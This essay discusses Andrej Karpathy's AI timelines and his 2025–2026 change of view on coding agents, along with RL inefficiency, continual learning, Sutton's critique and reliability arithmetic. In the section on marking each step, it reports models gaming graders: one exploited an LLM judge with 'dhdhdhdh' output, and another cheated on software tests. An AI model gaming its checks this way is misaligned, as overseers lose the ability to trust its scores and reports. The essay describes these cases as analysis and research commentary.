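Patel objected that the techniques in nanochat had already appeared in published papers. Karpathy replied that the models had learned the techniques but couldn't fit them into a codebase with its own style and assumptions. That is a weaker objection to short timelines than an inability to come up with new ideas, which may require a new kind of training. To fit known techniques into such a codebase, a model might only need to get better at reading code, and models were already improving at that quickly.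 Karpathy said that when he pasted the whole project into GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, its answers were surprisingly good compared with what existed a year earlier.

Nanochat is also only one project by one programmer. Mowshowitz suspected that Karpathy's bar for good code was extremely high and that his problems were unusually hard for a model, but he still counted the episode as evidence for longer timelines. He was right to, because the code inside a frontier lab is also full of custom parts that appear nowhere on the internet. A year later, OpenAI's agents still succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to serve its models. But Karpathy had tested the models of autumn 2025, and better ones came out within weeks.

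### The change of mind

On December 26, 2025, Karpathy posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer." The date comes from *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and the newsletter Ramblings of a Software Craftsman reprinted the text in *Karpathy* (2026). He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the tools released over the past year, and he attributed failing to do so to his own lack of skill, though two months earlier he had blamed the tools.

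Karpathy wrote in notes from January 2026 that in November he had written about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, while in December agents did 80% and he made edits. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming. The 80% is a rough share of the code and doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. He said the main benefit was that he could take on more projects, including some that had not been worth the effort before and others for which he had lacked the knowledge.

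He still had many complaints about agents. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, didn't ask for clarification, and didn't push back when they should. They might write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do, then shorten it as soon as he objected. He advised anyone using them for important code to watch them closely. But he now compared their mistakes to those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev", the kind of person companies do hire. In October he had said that nobody would hire these systems as interns.

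By late February he was more definite. In a post that Willison preserved, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". His example was a dashboard for analyzing video, which he described to an agent in plain English. The agent worked alone for 30 minutes, fixed the problems it ran into and delivered a finished program. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, the same job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. The article links his change of mind to two models released that winter, which it calls Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2.

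New models were probably the main cause but not the only one. In a talk in April, Karpathy said he had been on a break in December and had more time to experiment. He kept asking the agents for larger pieces of code, the pieces kept coming out fine, and eventually he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. The source is Karpathy (2026), *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which he had a language model prepare from a recording and then looked over. He also spent the break on side projects. He had already said in October that agents could write common kinds of code, and a video dashboard is probably much closer to that than nanochat is. His change of habits in December therefore doesn't establish whether agents could now handle unusual code.

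### Agents return to nanochat

Autoresearch, a system that Karpathy released in March 2026, is a better test because it puts agents to work on nanochat itself. A coding agent thinks of ways to improve the model's training and tries them one at a time. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days, about one every four minutes. The No Priors episode *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026) presented the system as agents running the full cycle of a piece of AI research without a person taking part. In the same interview, Karpathy said he hadn't written a line of code in months and was in a "state of psychosis" from trying to figure out what was possible (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*).

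Five months earlier, agents had been no help to Karpathy on the same codebase, but his goal had also changed. In October he wanted clean code arranged exactly the way he liked it, which only he could judge. In March he wanted a model that trained better, and a program can measure that, so Autoresearch does not show that agents had learned to write code to his taste.

Autoresearch does weaken the argument Karpathy had built on nanochat. Patel had asked about copies of a model searching for small improvements to the next one, and autoresearch carries out such a search on a small scale. A variant of the method also worked on Liquid, software for web page templates that people had already tuned for years. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, who created Liquid in 2005, ran around 120 automated experiments on it, after which it processed templates 53% faster in benchmarks. Willison thought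 the project would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 existing tests, which let the agent check that each change had not broken anything. Both projects were therefore limited to improvements that a computer could score, and neither tested whether an agent could decide what a lab should try to build next.

### The move to Anthropic

In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team. Axios reported that he would help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. The previous October he had been running Eureka Labs, his education company, and had told Patel that he wasn't sure he could improve on what the labs were doing. He explained the move by saying that the next few years of work on LLMs would be "especially formative". That is not a forecast of AGI, and he might well have taken the job while still believing in a ten-year timeline. But he had cited the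 models' weakness at AI research as a reason for his longer timelines, and his work now involves using a model to do such research.

The timing of Karpathy's change of mind makes it more convincing. He revised his view of agents between December and March, when he was independent and had recently called the industry's claims overblown. Since May, he has been writing while employed by a company that sells a coding agent.

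In a post of October 2026, Karpathy divided the world's population by its experience of AI. He estimated that about six billion people have barely used an LLM, another one to two billion occasionally use free chatbots, and some 20 million use the best commercial models for professional technical work. Only around 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the labs, where thousands of agents can work together for weeks on one enormous software project. InternetUA's *Лише п'ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026) also quotes his reminder that less than a year earlier he had been typing code character by character.

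The figures are guesses, and outsiders can't check his description of the internal systems. His explanation for the gap is more useful. According to 华尔街见闻's summary in *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, many people never give a model a problem big enough to show what it can do, and many use only the free versions. Models have also improved much more at programming and mathematics than at everyday writing and advice. If he is right, an office worker and a programmer can honestly disagree about whether AI has changed much in the past year.

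### What he withdrew and what he did not

Karpathy has clearly withdrawn his claim that agents don't work for programming, but he has not publicly withdrawn his estimate of a decade. His January notes, the announcement of his move and his October post give no new date for an agent that could replace an employee, and as far as the public record shows, he has not given one elsewhere. Stories about his "complete" reversal are accurate about coding agents, but not if readers take them to mean that he now has a short timeline for AGI.

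There are good reasons why agents might progress faster in coding than in other work. In the October interview, Karpathy called coding the perfect first job for language models because code is text, the internet is full of it, and programmers already have tools that display exactly what an agent changed. A company trying to automate slide presentations has none of these advantages, since slides are visual and nobody had built a standard tool for comparing two versions of one. Patel doubted that this was the whole explanation, since he had struggled to get useful work out of models even on text-only tasks, such as picking clips from a transcript. Karpathy admitted that he didn't have a very good answer.

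By April he had a better one. He offered a rough formula for where models become unusually capable:

capability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Verifiability means a computer can check whether the work is right, which allows a model to practice. Training attention is how much effort labs put into that kind of task. Because the terms multiply, a very low score on any one is enough to keep a model weak. Programming scores high on all four. An employee's job mixes high-scoring and low-scoring tasks, and the low-scoring ones might include noticing that a request makes no sense or knowing when to ask the boss.

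Karpathy gave an example from MenuGen, an app he built that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. An agent wrote code that matched each payment to a user's account by email address. The code looked sensible, but people can pay with one address and log in with another, so some customers would not have received what they had bought. A person had to realize that the system needed permanent user IDs. In the same talk, he described professional programming with AI as coordinating "fallible agents", which suggests he saw them as needing supervision rather than as trusted colleagues. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, reviewed the evidence of acceleration in 2026 and also found it less decisive than it first looked, because models still struggled with complex, real-world tasks.

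Still, there is now much less reason to accept Karpathy's estimate of a decade. He said he based it on an intuition about how slowly things tend to go, and that intuition did not lead him to expect a change that was two months away. He had told Patel, though, that sudden shifts come with almost surprising regularity and that he expected more of them. Of the four problems he listed in October, insufficient intelligence is clearly less serious now. The lack of lasting memory is the most likely to justify a long wait.

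### The Remote Labor Index

Karpathy's standard for an agent was whether a manager would choose it over a person. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) published a test fairly close to this, the *Remote Labor Index*, in the same month as his interview. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and evaluators compare each result with a human professional's. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good, with no credit for partly completed projects.

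The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%, or one project in 40, which closely matched Karpathy's remark that agents just don't work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, a more than sixteenfold rise in 13 months. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison, so the top score is not yet typical of strong models.

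A score of 41% can't grow sixteenfold again, so a simple extrapolation works better with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose 27-fold, from about 1:39 to about 7:10. To reach 90%, they would have to rise another 13-fold, which at the same rate would take about ten months, until September 2027. Two data points are a very weak basis for a trend, and the remaining projects may be harder, which would slow progress. But even at a quarter of that rate, the score would reach 90% in early 2030, more than five years before Karpathy's decade is up.

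The index's standard is in one respect higher than Karpathy's, because it compares agents with paid professionals, and most managers would accept work from an intern that fell short of a professional's. But a client who gives projects to an agent with a 41% success rate doesn't know in advance which ones will be good, so someone has to check them all and redo more than half. Whether that is still cheaper than hiring a freelancer depends on how long the checking takes, which the score doesn't measure.

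The bigger difference is that a freelance project has a description, a deadline and a finished product, while an employee also has to learn who in the company knows what, which of last month's mistakes not to repeat, and what the boss means by "soon". Karpathy complained in October that you can't tell an agent something and have it remember, and an agent could score 100% on separate projects and still have this problem. OpenAI's automated research intern could have it too, because by definition the intern carries out well-defined tasks but doesn't have to get better at the job. A closer test of Karpathy's standard would give one agent 50 projects in a row for the same client and check whether the client had less to correct in the last ten than in the first ten.

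## Learning from rewards and from experience

An agent that did 50 projects for one client would normally start the last one with the same weights it had at the first. Training does change the weights, but Karpathy argued in October 2025 that even then a model learns very little from each attempt. Sutton goes further and thinks a system trained to imitate text is the wrong starting point for a machine that learns from experience.

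### One verdict per attempt

Karpathy told Patel that "reinforcement learning is terrible", though he said everything before it was much worse. He was objecting to outcome-based RL, in which the training program checks only the final answer. He gave an example of 100 attempts with 3 successes. If one of the three includes 2,000 tokens of a mistaken approach that the model later abandoned, training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the steps that solved the problem. Good steps appear in successful attempts more often than bad ones, so the errors average out, but only over many attempts.

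Information theory puts a number on how little each verdict teaches. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a model succeeds with probability p, a verdict carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If 3 of 100 attempts succeed, the success rate p is 0.03. A success is rare, so it carries about 5 bits of information, while a failure carries only 0.04. The average is 0.19 bits per attempt, so the 100 verdicts together carry about 19 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model has to produce a million tokens to get them, which Karpathy calls "sucking supervision through a straw."

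Pretraining appears to provide far more information by this measure, according to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits late in pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text. A million tokens of ordinary text would then provide about 3 million bits, around 150,000 times as much as the 100 verdicts.

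The gap widens as tasks get longer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per competition math problem in its first version and 23,000 in the May 2025 version. Ord guessed that a software task that takes a person an hour and a half would use a million tokens and yield at most one bit of information. A month-long project would also yield one bit, and an agent that could replace an employee would have to handle projects of that length.

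Ord cautioned that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a grader could raise them by awarding partial marks. He added that the bits differ in value, since knowing whether a task succeeded is worth much more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

### How 26 bytes can be enough

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) points out that RL sometimes produces strong gains within ten training steps, which is practically impossible in pretraining. Its explanation is that most of the information in text has little to do with any given task, while the few bits RL provides are all about whether the model succeeded. This would also explain why RL works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, since imitation provides information at every token but most of it concerns incidental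 details.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured how small a useful change to a model can be. They froze a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights and trained only 13 extra numbers, which take up 26 bytes. After RL on 7,500 math word problems, the model got 91% right. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead gave 83%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88% in another. Training more numbers helped surprisingly little. The average score across six math benchmarks was 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 54.6% with about 100,000.

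Thirteen numbers can't hold the rules of algebra, so the model must already have known nearly all the mathematics it needed. The July essay similarly argues that RL can teach a skill that is a few bits away from what the model already does, but can't teach language from scratch. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns from examples of the kind of work they want. After that, the model succeeds often enough for RL to reinforce its successes.

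*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes this limit mathematically. When only outcomes are rewarded, a model may, in the worst case, need exponentially many graded attempts to improve significantly on its pretrained version. For example, if a solution needs 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a teacher checked every step, the model could complete the solution in about 40 tries at individual steps. Real tasks are usually easier than the worst case because they allow several routes to a solution and a chance to correct mistakes.

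The information argument therefore gives little reason to expect RL to stall on skills that a model almost has, but more reason to expect uneven progress. Ord predicted that improvements from RL would spread less to untrained tasks than improvements from pretraining did, and gave the example of a DeepMind system that outplayed every human at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. The sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index is some evidence against his prediction, because freelance projects are varied. But labs may have trained their models on many more kinds of work, which would not help with jobs left out of the training.

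### Marking each step

The obvious remedy is to score every step, which researchers call process supervision. Checking a final answer only requires comparing it with the right one, but, as Karpathy explained, there is no simple automatic rule for how much credit a partial solution deserves. Labs therefore use another LLM to assign the scores. That LLM is a huge network with weaknesses, and models trained against it with RL tend to find them.

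In the case Karpathy described, a model's math scores jumped to perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The LLM judge that graded them had not been trained on such text and happened to give it full marks. Engineers can add the string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy thought a lab could train against an LLM judge for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. Software tests are harder to exploit, but the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol shows that models exploit them too.

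Karpathy said LLMs had no equivalent of how a person, after solving a problem, reviews which parts went well. He had seen papers that tried to add one, but nothing convincing at the scale of a frontier lab. He thought the field needed perhaps three to five more major changes to its algorithms.

One line of research from 2026 goes straight at his complaint. When a program crashes, the computer usually returns an error message, and ordinary RL ignores it and records only the failure. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put the message into the model's context window and use the better-informed model as a teacher. In notation close to that of *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026), the signal for token yₜ is

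log [ π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, z) / π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ],

where π is the probability the model assigns, x is the task and z is the feedback. If the error message cuts a token's probability from 60% to 6%, training pushes hard against that token. If the message makes no difference to a token, training leaves it alone. Hübotter and colleagues report that the method beat their comparison methods even when the only feedback was pass or fail, because it could use successful attempts as feedback on failed ones.

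*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to written critiques. The model revises its answer after a critique and is then trained to give the better answer the first time. Both methods depend on the model understanding the feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) calls this a basic limitation because self-distillation never trains the teacher to interpret feedback better. It is much easier to learn from an error message that names the faulty line than from a client who stops calling without explanation.

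### No equivalent of sleep

This training normally ends before people use the model. After that, a model can take in new information only through its context window, which Karpathy compares to working memory. Patel compares the 320 kilobytes per token that a model stores in its context window with the 0.07 bits per token it stores in its weights, a 35-million-fold gap. That gap exaggerates how much more a model learns from its context. Software can recompute the 320 kilobytes from the text and the weights, so a token can't add more information than it takes to specify it, which is about 17 bits for Llama 3. That is still over 200 times the 0.07 bits.

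Karpathy suggested that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that sleep distills part of it into the brain's weights. He imagined a similar stage for LLMs, in which the model would review what had happened, generate practice material from it and train a small set of extra weights for each user. Storing these weights would be easy. If each user's update were 26 bytes, as in Morris and colleagues' experiment, a billion users would need 26 gigabytes, although 26 bytes could hardly hold a year's worth of facts about a user's office.

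Patel asked whether lasting memory might emerge if labs rewarded models for doing well over many sessions, just as learning from context emerged from pretraining. Karpathy doubted it, because a model starts every session from the same place. Mowshowitz agreed that current techniques wouldn't produce it automatically, but he expected other techniques to work without great difficulty.

The main obstacle to continual learning is that updating a whole model on a single new example damages things the model already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Khurram Javed, who founded the startup Oak Lab with Sutton, explained this in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, avoids the problem by collecting data from many users and updating its Tab and Composer models in large batches. Javed counts both as real examples of continual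 learning, but he wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with what 100,000 other people want to teach theirs.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable." His proposed cure gives each weight its own learned step size, which controls how far a new example can move it. Most weights barely move, so most old knowledge survives. A second algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Sutton's wider design, in which every component keeps learning. Javed said an existing LLM couldn't switch to these methods, and a developer would have to train a new one from scratch. Sutton's claim is still a prediction for large models, and he hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

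Other companies are working on the same problem. Adaption Labs is betting on smaller models that adapt as people use them (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). NeoCognition raised $40 million for agents that learn on the job (The Next Web, *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*). The funding shows that investors consider the problem valuable, but not that either company is close to solving it.

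### Ten versions of the same thought

Karpathy's imagined sleep requires a model to write its own study material, and he thought this material would lack variety. He said people use a book to prompt their own thinking, or go to a book club and argue about it. An LLM can also write reflections on a chapter, and each one looks fine, but ten of them come out nearly the same. As an example, he said ChatGPT had only about three jokes. He described such output as "silently collapsed" because no single sample reveals the repetition.

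Training on this material narrows the range further. If a model gives an interpretation of a chapter 5% of the time, the chance that none of ten samples contains it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Training on those ten samples then makes it rarer still. Karpathy thought labs had little reason to fix this, because most users don't need variety. A lab could reward more varied output, but the model might drift into rare words or a language of its own. He gave no measurements and said he hadn't run those experiments.

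Morris and colleagues' analysis supports part of his argument. They write that a model's own attempts contain no useful signal for getting better at a task unless a reward is attached. Yet RL routinely trains on a model's own output, and it works because something outside the model separates the good attempts from the bad. An agent can similarly test its ideas about a codebase by running the code. It has no comparable test for its thoughts about a novel, so collapse should be a bigger obstacle to learning taste than to learning programming.

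Sutton rejects all self-generated training data. He thinks any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one, which includes what other people are thinking. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang of Sequoia, pointed out that some self-driving companies had trained their cars mainly in simulation, with good results. In response, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build and correct the simulators. The need for engineers is a strong objection to using simulation for every job, but a profitable job may well justify hiring them.

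### The cognitive core

Karpathy also suspects that LLMs memorize too much. A model can reproduce a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person can do. He thinks people's poor memory is an advantage because it forces them to look for patterns. He blamed the agents' trouble with nanochat on too much memorization.

He therefore wants to separate the procedures for solving problems, which he calls the cognitive core, from most of the facts. He guessed a billion weights might be enough for the core, compared with roughly a trillion in the largest models. The small model would detect when it needed a fact and look it up. He said much of the internet is junk, and networks have to be huge partly because they memorize it. Stronger models could clean up the training text and then help train a smaller one. Patel thought the core might be smaller still, since an OpenAI model with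 20 billion weights already outperformed the original GPT-4, which had over a trillion.

Mowshowitz predicts that Karpathy's idea of a core with few facts of its own is wrong. He thinks a version of himself who was just as clever but knew far less would in practice be rather dumb. The results from Morris and colleagues slightly support him, since larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best scores. But larger models differ in more than the facts they have memorized, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Even if Karpathy is right, such a core would depend more than today's models do on finding and remembering information.

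### Sutton's squirrels and Karpathy's ghosts

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, Sutton criticized LLM pretraining because the model learns what a person wrote in a given situation, whereas people and animals learn by doing something and seeing what happens. According to Sutton, an LLM can predict what somebody would say but not what will happen, and it won't change if events turn out differently. He also considers a goal essential to intelligence, and he doesn't count next-token prediction as one because the prediction has no influence on what comes next. Without a goal, he argues, nothing makes one answer better than another.

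Patel objected that RL does give LLMs a goal, and that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system only has to work out the consequences of known rules, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. That reply doesn't work well for coding agents, because during training an agent changes a program, runs it, and may get an error it did not predict, and the outcome changes its weights. Sutton's description fits pretraining much better than it fits the training that follows. His objection still applies once the model is in use, because this learning then stops.

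He also cited his influential 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many people cite it in favor of LLMs. Sutton thinks LLMs have features of both kinds of method, since they use enormous amounts of computing power but depend on a finite supply of human text. When Patel asked why a lab couldn't start with an LLM and add experience, Sutton conceded that it could in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. That is a claim about how researchers behave, and labs' heavy spending on RL since then suggests that they are not locked in.

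The two men disagree most about animals. Sutton said that nobody shows an infant which muscles to move, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel brought up Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called imitation a small addition to trial and error.

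Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so the ability must come from evolution. Labs can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain on human text as a practical substitute, which he calls "crappy evolution." He calls the result a ghost, an entity that imitates people and exists only in software. Patel pointed out that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mainly supply a way of learning. Karpathy agreed that some learning algorithm takes over after birth, but he thinks pretraining also supplies more than knowledge.

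In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, as quoted by the blogger lnebres, Karpathy wrote that ghosts, his term for LLMs, might relate to animals as planes do to birds. He thought developers might make ghosts more animal-like over time, or the two might always be different. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that AI has to learn as a squirrel does. It doesn't show that a ghost can do an employee's job without lasting memory, and Karpathy didn't think a ghost could.

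Sutton's position has since moved closer to Karpathy's in one respect. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he credited LLMs with roughly a quarter of intelligence. Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the big disagreement was over stopping there. These views are much milder than calling LLMs a dead end. Even so, The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient". It also reports his argument that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. The new mathematics that OpenAI's models produced in October 2026 is strong evidence that generative AI can make real discoveries, at least in a field where a checker can evaluate the output.

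David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who played a central role in AlphaGo, is also pursuing AI that learns from experience. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Silver wants an "era of experience" in which AI discovers things that people don't know. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought it was a mistake, but it later proved key to winning. Human raters would probably have marked it down, so a model trained on their ratings would have learned to avoid it. This is a serious problem for training on human ratings, but not for training on mathematics or code that a computer checks. According to Fortune (2026), Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, in Europe's largest seed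 round ever.

### Whether notes can replace learning

Mowshowitz isn't convinced that continual learning deserves so much attention. He cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's point that a developer can, in theory, put everything a model needs into the context window. He also thinks developers have done remarkably little to imitate lasting memory by other means. He considers the number of examples needed to learn something a more important difference between models and people, and Sutskever also emphasizes this problem.

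A very long context takes a lot of memory. An office worker who reads and writes 20,000 tokens a day would go through 5 million in a working year. At 320 kilobytes per token, the model would need 1.6 terabytes of fast memory to hold that one worker's year. If an agent instead wrote a page of notes each working day, about 700 tokens, a year's notes would come to 175,000 tokens and 56 gigabytes, and it could load only the pages it needed. Karpathy also mentioned sparse attention, used in DeepSeek's v3.2 model, which reduces the computation for long windows by using only part of the text for each new token.

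Notes work well for facts and preferences, such as a client's dislike of pie charts, but less well for skills. Javed described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, and written instructions would be no substitute for that practice. Notes also don't help if the model fails to act on them. The agents working on nanochat misread Karpathy's unusual code even though they had it in context. Mowshowitz had also seen models repeat a mistake because nothing he told them could override what they had learned in training. These were 2025 models, and later ones may follow their context better.

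How much this matters depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder could probably manage with notes and regular retraining. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October 2026, and a frontier lab can train its next model on what its agents have learned, much as Cursor does with its users' data. Karpathy's intern has to remember what the boss explained days earlier, and it works for a small company that can't retrain the model.

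## Reliability, adoption and economic growth

An agent that got every tenth step wrong would be hard to employ, even if it remembered everything its boss told it. Karpathy told Patel that many of his intuitions about this come from his five years leading Tesla's work on self-driving cars, which left him "very unimpressed by demos" and reinforced his long timelines. He also expects AI to spread through the economy so gradually that growth stays at about 2% a year.

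### The march of nines

Karpathy calls making a system reliable a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He says every nine takes about the same work. A good demonstration needs only the first nine, so it can appear many years before a reliable product. In five years at Tesla, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", and he said there were still more to go.

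The later nines of reliability matter most in long jobs. If an agent gets each of a job's n steps right with probability r, and steps fail independently of one another, the whole job succeeds with probability rⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 20-step job | 200-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% |

LeCun makes a related argument about the tokens in a single answer.

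The table also shows that each extra nine lets an agent take on a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is encouraging because, if nines arrive at a steady pace, the length of a feasible job grows exponentially. METR's time horizons grew this way. On the strictest count, their rise to 11.3 hours over the 16 months to June 2026 amounts to one nine about every 14 months, compared with one every 20 to 30 months for Tesla.

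But employers need much higher reliability than 50%. If failures are independent, a model with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks that take about one minute. The same assumption gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to the 15 minutes METR measured, so independence is a reasonable assumption for METR's tasks.

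### From nines to a decade

Karpathy never calculated a date from the march of nines, but a reconstruction shows how his experience at Tesla could lead to his forecast. If the agents of late 2025 had one nine of reliability and a dependable agent would need five, adding the other four at Tesla's pace of two or three every five years would take roughly seven to ten years.

The choice of five nines is the weak point. Karpathy's milestone was an agent that a manager would hire like an intern, and no intern gets 99,999 steps out of 100,000 right. If three nines are enough, the same arithmetic gives a date between early 2029 and late 2030. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, the next could come sooner than the last, because labs have been adding chips and staff, and agents now do some of the work themselves.

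Karpathy said the bar for reliability should be high because mistakes in serious software can be as bad as mistakes on the road or worse, such as when a security flaw leaks the Social Security numbers of millions of people. Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. An equally careful coding agent would make mistakes more often, because it produces seven years' worth of code in much less time. Karpathy added that software engineering covers far more situations than driving.

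This is a good argument for requiring many nines of reliability from an agent that changes important software without supervision. It is weaker when applied to interns, because companies normally have someone else review an intern's code before it reaches millions of customers.

### Checking and retrying

An agent can be much more reliable over a long job if something checks each step. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right, and a test catches 90% of its mistakes and never rejects good work. Whenever a step fails the test, the agent tries again. One wrong step passes for every 90 correct ones, so about 98.9% of accepted steps are correct, a gain of nearly one nine without any improvement in the model. The 20-step job now succeeds 80% of the time, up from 12%, and the agent needs only about 10% more attempts.

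Programmers already have tests like this, such as the ones that let Lütke's agents work on Liquid. For a marketing plan or a difficult email, a person usually has to check the draft by reading it, so the time saved depends on how quickly they can spot what is wrong.

Retrying also only helps if the second attempt has a real chance of being different. If an agent repeats the same misunderstanding every time, 50 attempts are worth little more than one. Karpathy's agents, for example, would probably have produced the same unwanted container if he had run them on nanochat again.

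### How far the comparison with cars goes

Self-driving has a long history of demonstrations that looked close to a product. Karpathy mentioned a truck from Carnegie Mellon University that drove itself in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, gave him a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close to a product.

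Patel raised several objections to using this history as a guide to AI agents. The first was that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person waving cars down the road. Language models, including those that handle images, already have some of that understanding. Putting one into a new industry might therefore be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

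Karpathy agreed that a general model has an advantage, and suggested that a special-purpose system may be harder to build because its abilities don't come from something more general. But he said that LLMs were still fallible and had many gaps, and he wasn't sure how much understanding developers were getting without extra work.

Karpathy conceded more on the point that AI models are cheaper to copy than robotaxis. Another robotaxi requires another car full of sensors, while another copy of a model requires only computing time. He said working with bits is "a million times easier" than working with anything that touches the physical world, and he would expect industry to adopt software much faster. Patel also pointed out that a car has to react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run. Karpathy thought that was roughly right, but said speed will also matter for an AI service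 with enough users.

He also agreed that failure in many tasks is less serious than the failures that held back self-driving cars. His example was vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and accepts the model's code without studying it. If a weekend project crashes, its owner can restart it, so one or two nines of reliability may be enough for this kind of work.

The comparison with self-driving cars holds best for issues outside the technology itself. Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo, which protesters in San Francisco did to stop the cars. He also asked about the law, insurance, public opinion and the equivalent of the remote workers who help cars that get stuck. Most of these questions would apply to an AI accountant even if it never made an arithmetic error.

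Together, the objections mean that the ten years self-driving cars took don't support Karpathy's ten-year estimate for agents. Cars needed perception, hardware and very high reliability all at once, and few office jobs need all three. But the objections don't refute the more general lesson that a convincing demonstration is a poor guide to how much work is left.

### Where self-driving stands in late 2026

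When Patel asked in October 2025 why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy replied that it hadn't happened yet. For him, the job is finished when people no longer need a driver's license. He said that Waymo had very few cars and that they weren't economical. He called the empty driver's seat a little deceptive because remote staff were helping, so "we haven't actually removed the person," only moved them out of sight. He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system, but he thought Tesla, his former employer, had the more scalable approach.

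Waymo has grown quickly since then. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). These latest expansions took far less time than the first city did, as Patel's comparison would predict.

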